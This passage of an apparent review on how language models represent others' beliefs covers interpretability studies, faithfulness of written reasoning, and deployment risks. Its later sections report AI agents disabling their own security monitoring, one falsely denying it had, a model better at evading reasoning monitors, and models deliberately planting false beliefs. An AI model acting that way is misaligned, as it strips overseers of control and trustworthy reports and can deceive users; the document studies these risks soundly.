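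### Separating a belief from reality

Ordering IDs explain how a model finds Carla's drink, but not how it distinguishes a belief from a conflicting fact about the same object. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for small parts of the activations that control the answer.

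One such part, called a slot, holds a colour. Copying in the slot from an example with another colour changed the answer to that colour. A slot identified from questions about beliefs kept 87% to 95% of its full effect on questions about reality across three models. So the slot stores a colour without marking it as Anna's belief.

A second part, the router, acts at the question and selects which colour the model reports. When the researchers copied in a belief router from a sentence about a different object in a different colour, the answer always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never to the colour in the other sentence. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing a separate reality router reduced accuracy on facts from 100% to 2%.

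Steele and colleagues also show that being able to read information from a model's activations isn't enough to establish where the model uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour words identified perfectly whether each came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the slot at those words, which controls the reported colour, doesn't select between belief and reality, so someone who relied on the probe would have looked for the selection in the wrong place.

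Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report that Pythia-1B, a small model, uses separate attention heads to answer questions about beliefs and about facts. In their example, the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, but James believes it is in Los Angeles. Disabling one head reduced accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts remained at 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. The prompt states James's belief outright, so the model may simply have repeated the city attributed to him, and the questions require no inference about what he saw or why he acted.

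### Whether one mechanism serves many social tasks

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) investigated whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, such as when they are being ironic. They tested 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did better on one kind tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

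A generally better model should do better on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tests, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers found that theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. This strengthens the evidence, but those two tests cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, not general reasoning.

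They then used functional localisation, a method from brain research, to find units involved in theory of mind. They compared stories that require theory of mind with similar stories that don't. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus route's departure time after printing the schedule. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's involves a belief.

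A unit here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. The researchers selected up to 1% of all units, choosing ones whose values differed reliably between the two kinds of story. In 20 models, they set these units to zero and repeated the tests. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units whose values differed least.

Disabling the units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, slightly more than disabling the control units did. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the drops were 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, respectively 0.06 and 0.07 more than with the control units. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from disabling any units at all.

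Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They had predicted that disabling the units would harm pragmatic reasoning more than general language ability, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. The extra damage came mainly from units found with stories about false beliefs and economic games. Units found with stories about communication, which should matter most for pragmatics, didn't have the expected effect. Disabling the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where, about as much as it harmed the social tasks.

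Language models may track beliefs with a mechanism they also use outside social reasoning. Sahin and colleagues compared a false belief about a food truck that has moved, a photograph of the truck taken before it moved, and Python code in which a variable either keeps a list's old values or changes along with the list. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same heads in the middle layers detected whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date. Later heads then retrieved the old or the current value.

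Activation changes derived from the photographs shifted answers about beliefs 111% as much as changes derived from beliefs did, and changes derived from code shifted them 75% as much. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. Changes derived from beliefs had 68% of the full effect on questions about photographs and 36% on questions about code. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues point out that models may also have belief-specific mechanisms that their experiments didn't find. They have not tested goals, nested beliefs or beliefs that change more than once.

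### Parameters that affect theory of mind

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed a model's parameters (the fixed numbers it learns in training) rather than its activations. They estimated which parameters most affect answers to theory-of-mind questions, excluded those most important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters substantially reduced theory-of-mind scores, while random changes did not. Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 66.9% to 43.4%.

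The sensitive parameters affect rotary positional encoding, which lets attention heads take account of how far apart two tokens are. Changing them also made the models worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge. The instruction-trained Llama-3-8B even improved on one kind of false-belief question, from 87.5% to 96%, although the average over all versions fell. So the finding doesn't mean that theory of mind resides in a few parameters. A model that loses track of where things are in a text will struggle to work out who saw what. That explanation would fit with ordering IDs, though nobody has shown that these parameters support lookbacks.

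Wu and colleagues also tried many settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, so the typical effect is probably smaller. They found no comparable pattern in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding, and its score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. Models with different designs may therefore support the same ability in different ways.

### Attributing minds without reasoning differently about them

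Deciding whether something has a mind is another social task that might share mechanisms with belief tracking. Developers train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, which could harm the chatbots' reasoning about other minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of three small models in two ways. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' ratings of their own mindedness rose from 2.2 to 4.8 with one change and to 7.0 with the other. Their ratings of animals rose from 4.0 to 5.6 and 7.5, respectively, while their ratings of people changed little.

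Theory-of-mind performance stayed about the same. With the first change, scores on two tests moved by less than 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. The result was less clear in the team's earlier report, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), where accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by about 4 points, a drop just short of statistical significance.

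The results suggest that, in these models, judging what has a mind is largely separate from working out what a person believes. But the separation may depend on training. The researchers mention that suppressing claims of consciousness lowered theory-of-mind scores when they began the study, but that this changed as developers released new models.

### Larger models and joint inference

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those that now come close to human scores. Llama-3.1-405B is the main exception. Outside researchers can't examine or alter the activations of closed models. Reasoning models are also harder to study because they write out many steps before answering.

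*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that probes work on large reasoning models, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy factual questions, a probe could often predict the model's final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the reasoning more often accompanied a real change in the predicted answer. The study tested probes only on a model's own answers, so developers would need to test them directly on the beliefs a model attributes to other people before relying on such readings in a deployed system.

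The larger gap is in joint inference. Most of these experiments test one belief in a short story where what the person saw is stated. Steele and colleagues say they don't test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs. Zhu and colleagues come closest, by asking models to infer a belief from an action. They found that the directions they steered along respond to words about what the character wants, does and sees, but they didn't find how the model combines this information.

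A more direct test could use the earlier kitchen example, where Ann's walk to the cabinet raises the probability that she thinks the mug is in it if she wants tea, but not if she wants water. Researchers could change only a model's internal representation of her goal, from water to tea, and see whether the model then assigns a higher probability to that belief. None of these studies includes this test.

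## What it takes for social reasoning to be interpretable

If researchers found where a model represents Ann's goal and how it combines that goal with her walk to the cabinet, they would understand the model better, but this wouldn't help Ann notice that a household robot had misjudged what she knows. People use "interpretability" for both kinds of understanding, and for two other things.

| What people call interpretable | Example from the mug scene | How to check it |
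|---|---|---|
| A readable intermediate state | Before answering, the system writes "Ann thinks the mug is on the table" | Read it |
| A plausible explanation | The system adds that she will go to the table because she missed Ben's move | Ask people whether it makes sense |
| A faithful explanation | The same sentence, if her missing the move really is what produced the answer | Change that entry and see whether the answer changes |
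| A known internal mechanism | Researchers know which attention heads retrieve the word "table" | Alter the activations |

A system can have one of these without the others. Suppose it reads the original story, writes "Ann thinks the mug is on the table" and answers that she will go to the table. The note is readable and correct, and makes the answer look well reasoned. But the system may have learned from thousands of similar stories that whoever comes back goes to the first place mentioned, and would have answered "table" without any note. The original story can't reveal this shortcut, because the note leads to the same answer. A story in which Ben phones Ann about the mug could reveal it, because the system might correctly write "Ann thinks the mug is in the cabinet" and still answer "table".

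Finding a mechanism can also leave important questions open. Sahin and colleagues found attention heads that detect when a belief no longer matches the world. They add that their stories have a regular structure, so the models could be using strategies that don't generalise to flexible reasoning about other minds. Their results also don't provide anything Ann could read.

### Five requirements

These gaps suggest what a system should do if people are to inspect and correct its joint reasoning:

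1. It records whose belief each entry describes, and on what evidence. "The mug is on the table" could be Ann's belief, Ben's guess about her belief or the system's own mistake. If the entry cites Ann's absence during the move, someone who knows about the phone call can see what the system missed.
2. It keeps facts apart from each person's view of them. A robot that recorded only Ann's view would look for the mug on an empty table. One that recorded only the facts wouldn't know that she needs telling.
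3. It keeps rival hypotheses and the probability of each combination. Otherwise, as in the earlier kitchen example, learning whether Ann wants tea or water can't correctly change its estimate of where she thinks the mug is.
4. Its answer changes correctly when someone edits an entry. Changing Ann's belief from "table" to "cabinet" should change where the system expects her to walk, but not where it thinks the mug is. Changing the mug's colour should change neither.
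5. Someone can trace an error to the stage that caused it, such as reading the story, working out what Ann saw or predicting her action.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also treats updating several hypotheses as a main challenge for AI assistants, because a person's later actions can overturn an early guess.

It takes an experiment to check that a system uses its record, because reading the record only shows what it contains. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a strict standard for the editing test. Changing a relevant written step should systematically change the answer. Adding the same amount of text without that content shouldn't have the same effect, since extra text also gives a model more computation. And the model's internal state shouldn't already determine the answer before the model writes the step.

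The editing test is hard to interpret if the system still has access to the story. Suppose the story makes clear that Ann missed the move, and somebody edits the record to show that she knows about it. A competent system might discount the edit as an error and still answer "table", so the unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the system normally relies on the record.

### Mediation and history bypass

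The way to remove this ambiguity is to take the story away. Mediation is the condition that a prediction depend only on the recorded state and the action. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, study it in text-based games, where a player types a command and reads what happens. Let h be the history so far, s the record that the system writes from it, a the next action and o what the player observes afterwards. The record is sufficient if

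P(o | h, a) = P(o | s, a),

which means that someone who has the record would predict no better by also knowing the history. Under strict mediation, the system writes s, loses access to h, and has to predict from s and a. For a question about Ann, the question takes the place of the action.

If the system can still consult the history when it predicts, it can use information that isn't in the record. Gao and colleagues call this history bypass. Suppose Ben moves the mug to the cabinet, Ann sees him do it in half the stories, and nine times in ten she goes where she thinks the mug is. A strictly mediated system, which predicts from the record alone, might record only "the mug is in the cabinet and Ann wants tea". The best it can do then is give the cabinet a probability of 0.5 in every story, when the right figure is 0.9 if Ann saw the move and 0.1 if she didn't, so its errors show that the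 record is missing something. With history bypass, a system could record "it is Tuesday" every time and still predict 0.9 and 0.1 from the story.

Gao and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. If a strictly mediated system predicts perfectly, its record must be sufficient, because the system can't make different predictions for two histories that have the same record. With history bypass, a system can predict perfectly even if its record contains no information about the history. They call the state unidentifiable in that case, because the quality of the record can't be judged from the quality of the predictions.

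Their guarantee covers only the next observation, so a record sufficient for predicting Ann's next step might leave out something that matters an hour later. They also write that poor predictions show that the record is insufficient, but the problem could instead be in the stage that predicts from the record.

A record can be sufficient for the system's later stages and still mislead a person who reads it. For example, a system could write "the kettle is blue" whenever Ann had missed the move, and its later stages could learn to use that entry. Besides testing for mediation, we therefore also need to check that the entries mean what they appear to mean.

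### Enforcing mediation in text

Gao and colleagues use one language model for three tasks, each with its own prompt. The model first reads the history and writes the current state as a list of facts. It then writes the next state, given the current state and an action. Finally, it writes what the player will observe, given the next state and the action. Only the first prompt contains the history.

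Training such a system is awkward because the usual methods make small numerical adjustments, which are impossible with written words. GRPO, a common alternative, has the model write several continuations of a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. But if the state and the prediction are in one continuous text, the model can use the history while predicting.

The researchers' version, factorized GRPO, branches instead. The model writes several states for one history, several next states for each of those, and several observations for each next state, with a fresh prompt every time. A program scores the final observations by how well their facts match the true ones, and gives each earlier step the average score of its branches. A state scores well only if the later steps can predict well from it alone. The model is also rewarded for keeping the predicted observation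 consistent with the recorded facts, avoiding repetition and leaving out unnecessary facts. To check whether facts are necessary, the program deletes them from the state and tests whether the prediction gets worse, a simple form of the editing test.

They tested this in TextWorld, where players collect ingredients and follow recipes, and in ScienceWorld, which has 30 types of simple science task. Both simulators hold the true state, so the researchers could check the system's record against it. The table gives F1 scores for the hardest predictions, those that depend on the most facts. A score of 1 means the system listed all the right facts and no wrong ones.

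| Game and model size | Prediction with no record | Prediction with history bypass | Prediction under strict mediation | Record with history bypass | Record under strict mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 4 billion parameters | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
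| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

The TextWorld results are the clearest evidence for the theory. The systems predicted about equally well with and without history bypass, but strict mediation made the records 21% to 25% better. The abstract's headline gain of 57% comes from the smaller model in ScienceWorld. There, the system with history bypass predicted much worse than one with no record, so it may have trained badly. The systems with and without bypass also used different training methods, so bypass may not account for the whole difference.

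Strict mediation helped more when the systems had to predict several steps ahead from their own earlier predictions. The largest gain, 98%, was for the smaller model's record in TextWorld after nine steps. But its score rose only from 0.106 to 0.210, so most of the record was still wrong or missing.

Even for the next step, no record in the table scored above 0.624, though some predictions were considerably better. The models may have filled in facts from general knowledge, such as that kitchens usually contain a fridge. Mediation doesn't prevent this, because a model that knows where people usually keep mugs can use that knowledge whatever the record contains.

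Neither game involves anyone's beliefs except the player's incomplete knowledge of the world, so these results don't show how well strict mediation would work for people like Ann and Ben.

### How S3AP, MENTIS and AutoToM compare

The systems described earlier meet different requirements:

| Requirement | S3AP | MENTIS | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief, and on what evidence | Names the person, but the evidence may be in an earlier moment | Has a separate record of what the person can observe | Links each belief to an observation |
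| Facts apart from views | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival hypotheses with probabilities | No | No, it scores rival actions | Yes |
| Answer changes when someone edits an entry | Not guaranteed, because the answering model sees the story | More likely, because the scoring stage doesn't see the story | Yes, for the probabilities |
| Errors traceable to a stage | Partly, between writing the record and using it | Yes, to one of six stages | Yes, to a hypothesis or a probability |

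Zhou and colleagues list "inspectability" among S3AP's design principles, meaning that people can read and audit the record. There is some evidence that the answering model also uses the record. On ParaToMi, giving o1 records written by o3 corrected 69 of its errors and introduced 10 new ones. Records written by o3-mini, which answers these questions less accurately than o1, raised o1's score from 83.5% to 94.3%. The records therefore influence answers overall, but because of history bypass, we can't be sure that the record influenced any single answer. Researchers could test this further by withholding the story and editing single entries in the record.

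MENTIS comes closer to mediation, because its scoring stage doesn't receive the story. But that stage does receive the question, which can contain information that is missing from the record. In one of Fei and Zhao's illustrations, the question states that Alice wants to secretly delay Bob from finding a folder, so her goal would reach the scoring stage even if the record left it out.

Ordinary code makes the final choice from the table of scores, so the table faithfully explains that choice. MENTIS also saves the output of every stage, so an auditor can check whether the system misread the scene, assumed Alice knew something she couldn't have seen, misinterpreted an option, predicted an implausible outcome or scored it badly. But each of those stages is a language model, and its output doesn't show why the model produced it. If the scoring stage rates an action as inconsistent with Alice's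 beliefs, the log contains the score but not the calculation behind it.

The last step in AutoToM is arithmetic. If someone changes the probability that a tea-drinking Ann walks to the cabinet, Bayes' rule determines how much the conclusion changes. However, the hypotheses and probabilities still come from a language model, which could be using shallow cues. Zhang and colleagues include the question in the model's input when it generates hypotheses, which keeps them relevant but may also steer them towards an expected answer. If AutoToM has discarded as implausible the possibility that Ann knows about the move, adjusting the remaining probabilities won't restore it, so a person has to notice that it is missing.

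### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Most chatbots keep no such record. The closest thing a user can read is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. In those cases, faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in 2025. When models used a hint, the share of cases in which they mentioned it was often below 20%, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Training that rewarded correct outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the same result and adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other models.

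One reason may be that models often settle on an answer early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models, tested on seven sets of reasoning problems, often kept writing out reasoning after committing to an answer internally. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did this as accurately as another language model that had read all of the reasoning.

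*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measured how much models' internal computation depended on their written reasoning, and found cases where models wrote plausible steps but hardly relied on them. This resembles history bypass, because the model can get the answer from the question itself instead of from the steps.

Written reasoning does affect answers in other cases. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and compared 45,000 responses with and without them. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge this, so their later explanations could be unfaithful even though the reasoning had affected their answers.

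The difficulty of a problem seems to make a large difference to how much a model relies on its written reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which models relied more on their written steps when a problem needed more computation, and when developers had trained them to reason. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), researchers disguised hints, for example as long multiplications, so that some models could use them only by working them out in writing. The eleven models tested also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't need to, as long as nobody told them to hide it. OpenAI's November 2026 system card is less reassuring, because in some tests the company's new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

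These studies suggest where written reasoning about Ann would be least reliable, though they mostly don't concern other people's beliefs. A strong model can probably answer the standard mug question without writing anything, so its explanation may have little to do with its answer. It is more likely to need the written steps for a belief nested four deep.

Reading more carefully won't solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important individual reasoning steps appear with how much they affect the answer, and concludes that being legible does not make reasoning interpretable. Translating activations into words has a similar weakness. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, and its training rewards descriptions from which a program can reconstruct those activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without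 Explaining* (2026) points out that a description can meet this target without being faithful. For example, "The kettle is blue" would meet it if the sentence always stood for the same activations, even if they had nothing to do with kettles.

### Showing people what a model has inferred about them

A user such as Ann could spot some errors herself, because she knows what she believes and wants. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot interface that shows users part of how the model represents them. Probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The user can correct an attribute, which shifts the activations, and ask for a new answer.

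The researchers tested these shifts on 30 questions per attribute. Shifting along the directions used for display changed the answers as intended in 80% to 93% of cases. A separate set of probes, trained for control, succeeded in 93% to 100%, although it read the attributes slightly less accurately. TalkTuner uses one set of probes for the display and the other for corrections because the probes that read the attributes more accurately were less effective at changing them.

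Nineteen people tried TalkTuner. After six turns of conversation, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The dashboard helped explain the suggestions because it accurately showed the chatbot's mistaken classification. Other participants used the controls to uncover bias. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after they set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

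Later projects extend the idea. *Neural Transparency* (2025) replaces trained probes with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. Finding them takes less data than training probes. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) shows users the chatbot's own state instead of its model of them, and finds that this helps them judge changes in its behaviour. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews such interfaces and finds that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users.

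The Reflective Layer also shows people the evidence for its inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 people upload their ChatGPT histories. A language model then inferred things about them, gave each inference a confidence score and linked it to the messages it came from. Participants rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate. The links helped explain some of the mistakes. The system had treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant pasted in as a fact about that person. It had also inferred a habit from a single request by another participant, who wanted to reply that she had asked only once.

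However, a separate program made these inferences, so there is no evidence that ChatGPT also made them or used them in its answers. The Reflective Layer gives people readable claims with evidence. TalkTuner's picture is less detailed, but it has been shown to affect the answers. A system that met all five requirements would have to give people readable claims with evidence and also show that those claims affect its answers.

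Users can sometimes detect a bypass themselves. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) tested a chatbot that asks people about their daily routines and shows them the steps it follows. One participant traced a misstep in the conversation to a single wrong transition between steps. Another noticed that the chatbot's written instructions had captured the context better than its replies did, which means the system had recorded the right information without using it properly.

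None of these displays would show Ann that a robot thinks she believes her mug is on the table. The Reflective Layer's six categories include goals, but not beliefs about the world. Such beliefs can also change within seconds, so a display would have to update as quickly without constantly prompting her to confirm what it shows.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

One could argue that a system that passes enough varied tests doesn't need to be interpretable, since people rely on doctors and colleagues without inspecting their brains. This argument has some merit, because a readable explanation doesn't make a wrong prediction about Ann any better, and Huang and colleagues report that explanations of AI decisions have often done little to stop people from relying too much on those decisions.

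A common objection, which Fei and Zhao also raise, is that a system may pass tests by using surface cues. This matters most if the cues stop working in situations nobody tested. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows how this can happen with school mathematics problems, where a program can check every written step. On problems like those in training, models with correct answers nearly always had valid steps. On problems that needed longer reasoning, a correct answer was no longer a reliable sign of valid steps. Models trained on steps from unrelated problems answered 82% of the familiar type correctly but never wrote a valid solution.

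Knowing how a model solves one task can help predict which other tasks it will solve. Sahin and colleagues expect their result to hold in other theory-of-mind tasks only when they involve tracking how two states of affairs diverge. A high score on false-belief stories is therefore little reason to trust the same model's guesses about what people want.

Ann also needs a way to correct the robot's mistakes. She might learn from a test score that it is right about people 95% of the time, but she couldn't tell from that score whether it is right about her now. She could correct a mistake about her mug by changing the entry in a record that the robot actually uses.

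Behavioural tests are still essential, because editing a belief and checking the new answer is itself a behavioural test. Mediation makes these tests more informative by ruling out the story as another source of the answer.

### What readable categories cost

Fixed categories make a record easier to check but can leave out something that matters. Gao and colleagues measured how requiring a format affected the smaller model's predictions in TextWorld. When they rewarded only accurate predictions, the model scored 0.733 one step ahead, but most of its written states broke the format. Enforcing the format reduced the score to 0.685, and adding a reward for consistency between the recorded facts and the prediction raised it to 0.730. Nine steps ahead, the score fell from 0.408 to 0.345 with the format rule but rose to 0.570 with all the rewards. With all the rewards, then, the model wrote readable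 states with almost no loss in score at one step and a higher score at nine.

In TextWorld, the larger model also scored higher with a state written as facts (0.752) than with one stored as numbers that people can't read (0.641), though the two versions used different training methods. A system that predicted directly from the full history scored 0.762 on the same questions, so using a readable state lowered the score only slightly. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) finds that a written state helps mainly when a system has to keep track of changes, such as a move from the kitchen to the hallway. When the system can reuse an earlier observation, predicting directly from the history may work as well.

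People are harder to categorize than rooms and ingredients. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary gender category but removed it because their generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. Their method also assumes that the model represents each attribute independently. A record of Ann's mind could distort it similarly, for example by listing "wants tea" when she is undecided or "knows" when she half remembers.

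Strict mediation makes such omissions more harmful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their system, like the probabilistic ones, can't recover a fact that its first step misses, such as Ben's phone call. A system that still had access to the story might recover it. A second model could check the record against the story and correct the record before the system makes a prediction. The prediction would still depend only on the record, but its accuracy would depend on the second model detecting the missing call.

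## What it takes to deploy such reasoning safely

Even if Ann could read and correct everything a system recorded about her, the system could still use that record against her. Suppose an online shop's assistant infers from her questions that she wrongly thinks a kettle comes with a five-year guarantee. It could correct her, or keep quiet and take the order. In both cases it makes the same inference and predicts that she will buy the kettle if nobody corrects her, but it values the outcomes differently. Better inference can therefore make an assistant better at helping customers or at exploiting their mistakes, depending on what it values.

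More accurate predictions of what people think and how they will react reduce the harm from misreading them, but can also make manipulation more effective. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) presents a model that predicts how others will respond to a remark, and warns that it could help an agent pressure or manipulate people in a negotiation. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) also mentions manipulation, along with the risk that people will rely too much on a model's predictions of what others believe and intend.

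### When a system misreads someone

Mistakes about what a person knows or feels often lead only to the wrong help. If a robot wrongly infers that Ann saw it move her medicine, it won't tell her, and she will have to search for it. Mistakes about distress or consent can do much more damage.

Suppose a companion chatbot recognises 90% of users who are in serious distress and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 20 users in every 1,000 are in distress, it flags 18 of them and 98 others. It misses two people in distress, and only about one flag in six is correct, even though the system sounds 90% accurate. A chatbot that kept this probability, about 0.16, could ask how the person is doing instead of treating every flag as certain and alarming many people for no reason.

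Consent raises a further problem, because a person has to give it. If Ann says "fine" when a robot offers to throw out her old letters, she may be agreeing or may just want to end the conversation. Even if the robot has good reason to think she would agree, that doesn't mean she has agreed.

Brännström and Nieves (2026), in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, point out that many systems model a user from a snapshot, such as yesterday's messages, although the user's state may have changed since. They also cite the case of a man sentenced to nine years for attempting to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that appeared to encourage his violent intentions. The case doesn't show whether the chatbot failed to recognise his intentions or recognised them and went along, or whether he would have acted without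 it.

Experimental evidence from charity fundraising suggests that misjudging someone can be worse than not trying to judge them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals that were generic, tailored to the recipient, or tailored to the wrong kind of recipient. The wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse than the generic ones. In a care service, a wrong guess about someone's state of mind could lose that person's trust, which is more serious than a charity losing some money.

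### Instructions mistaken for permission

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team while working on a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat program, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's connection to the monitor to make it match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

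Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. They had to infer what someone meant by an instruction, which is inverse planning applied to speech. Someone who asks an agent not to send messages during a search probably wants to avoid bothering colleagues. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would want the security alerts off. The instruction raises that probability only if such an engineer is more likely than others to phrase a request this way. If not, the probability is at most one in 1,000, far too low to justify turning off the alerts.

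But the agents may have inferred correctly that people wanted the monitoring kept, and given more weight to finishing the task. We can't tell from their actions alone, just as watching Ann doesn't let us fully separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. The false denial is hard to explain as a misread instruction, although an agent could also be wrong about what it had done. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The remedy depends on the explanation, because better inference of intentions would help an agent that had misunderstood what people wanted, but not one that had understood and disregarded it.

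### An experiment in producing beliefs

To deceive someone, a system must be able to produce false beliefs as well as recognise them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can produce false beliefs purely by arranging what others see.

A reversed version of the false-belief test gives a model a goal to achieve, rather than telling it that Ben moved Ann's mug and asking where she thinks it is. In an example from the instructions for human participants, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

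A model could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change properties such as a laptop's charge. The characters always went where the model sent them and otherwise only watched. Some goals concerned what one character believes about another's belief, and some combined two or three basic goals that all had to hold at the end. Each of the 120 goals appeared in five settings, among them a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks in all. Forty people recruited online passed two practice tasks and then did 15 tasks each in a click-and-drag version.

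The researchers call a goal a false-belief goal if it contains any false beliefs, and a true-belief goal if it contains none. The table gives the share of tasks completed. The true-belief figures are calculated from the variances that Slater and colleagues report.

| Who did the task | 160 true-belief tasks | 440 false-belief tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
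| People | 89.4% | 54.8% | 34.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% | 40.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% | 35.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0.0% | 85.6 |

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the false-belief tasks and was the only model to outperform people on them. It did about as well as people on true beliefs. But its overall success rate varied more across the five settings, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that models rely more on associations between words and less on one general ability.

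All six models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The researchers call this a positive signal for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), but it is a weak one because the difference mostly reflects how much harder it is to produce a false belief. To give Olivia a false belief, a model has to control what she doesn't see, while a true belief requires no hiding. People showed a difference of almost 35 points, which isn't evidence that they are honest. The two Haiku models had the largest differences because they could hardly produce false beliefs.

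The difference was also smallest in the most capable model, as Slater and colleagues note. It could disappear if later models are even better at such planning. The researchers assigned every goal without giving a reason for it, so the results show what models can do when instructed but leave open when they would choose to deceive someone.

Whether a belief is true doesn't determine whether giving it to someone helps or harms them. A friend planning a surprise party creates a false belief, and few people would object. A shop assistant that shows Ann only the favourable reviews of a kettle gives her true beliefs about what those reviewers thought, but may leave her with a false impression of the kettle.

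### Other risks of reading people well

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists six risks from models with an advanced theory of mind. Three concern users: loss of privacy, deception, and people treating a system as more human than it is. The other three concern groups of AI agents. Slater and colleagues' results support the concern about deception, at least as regards models' ability to deceive. The agent that denied removing its monitor made a false statement outside any test.

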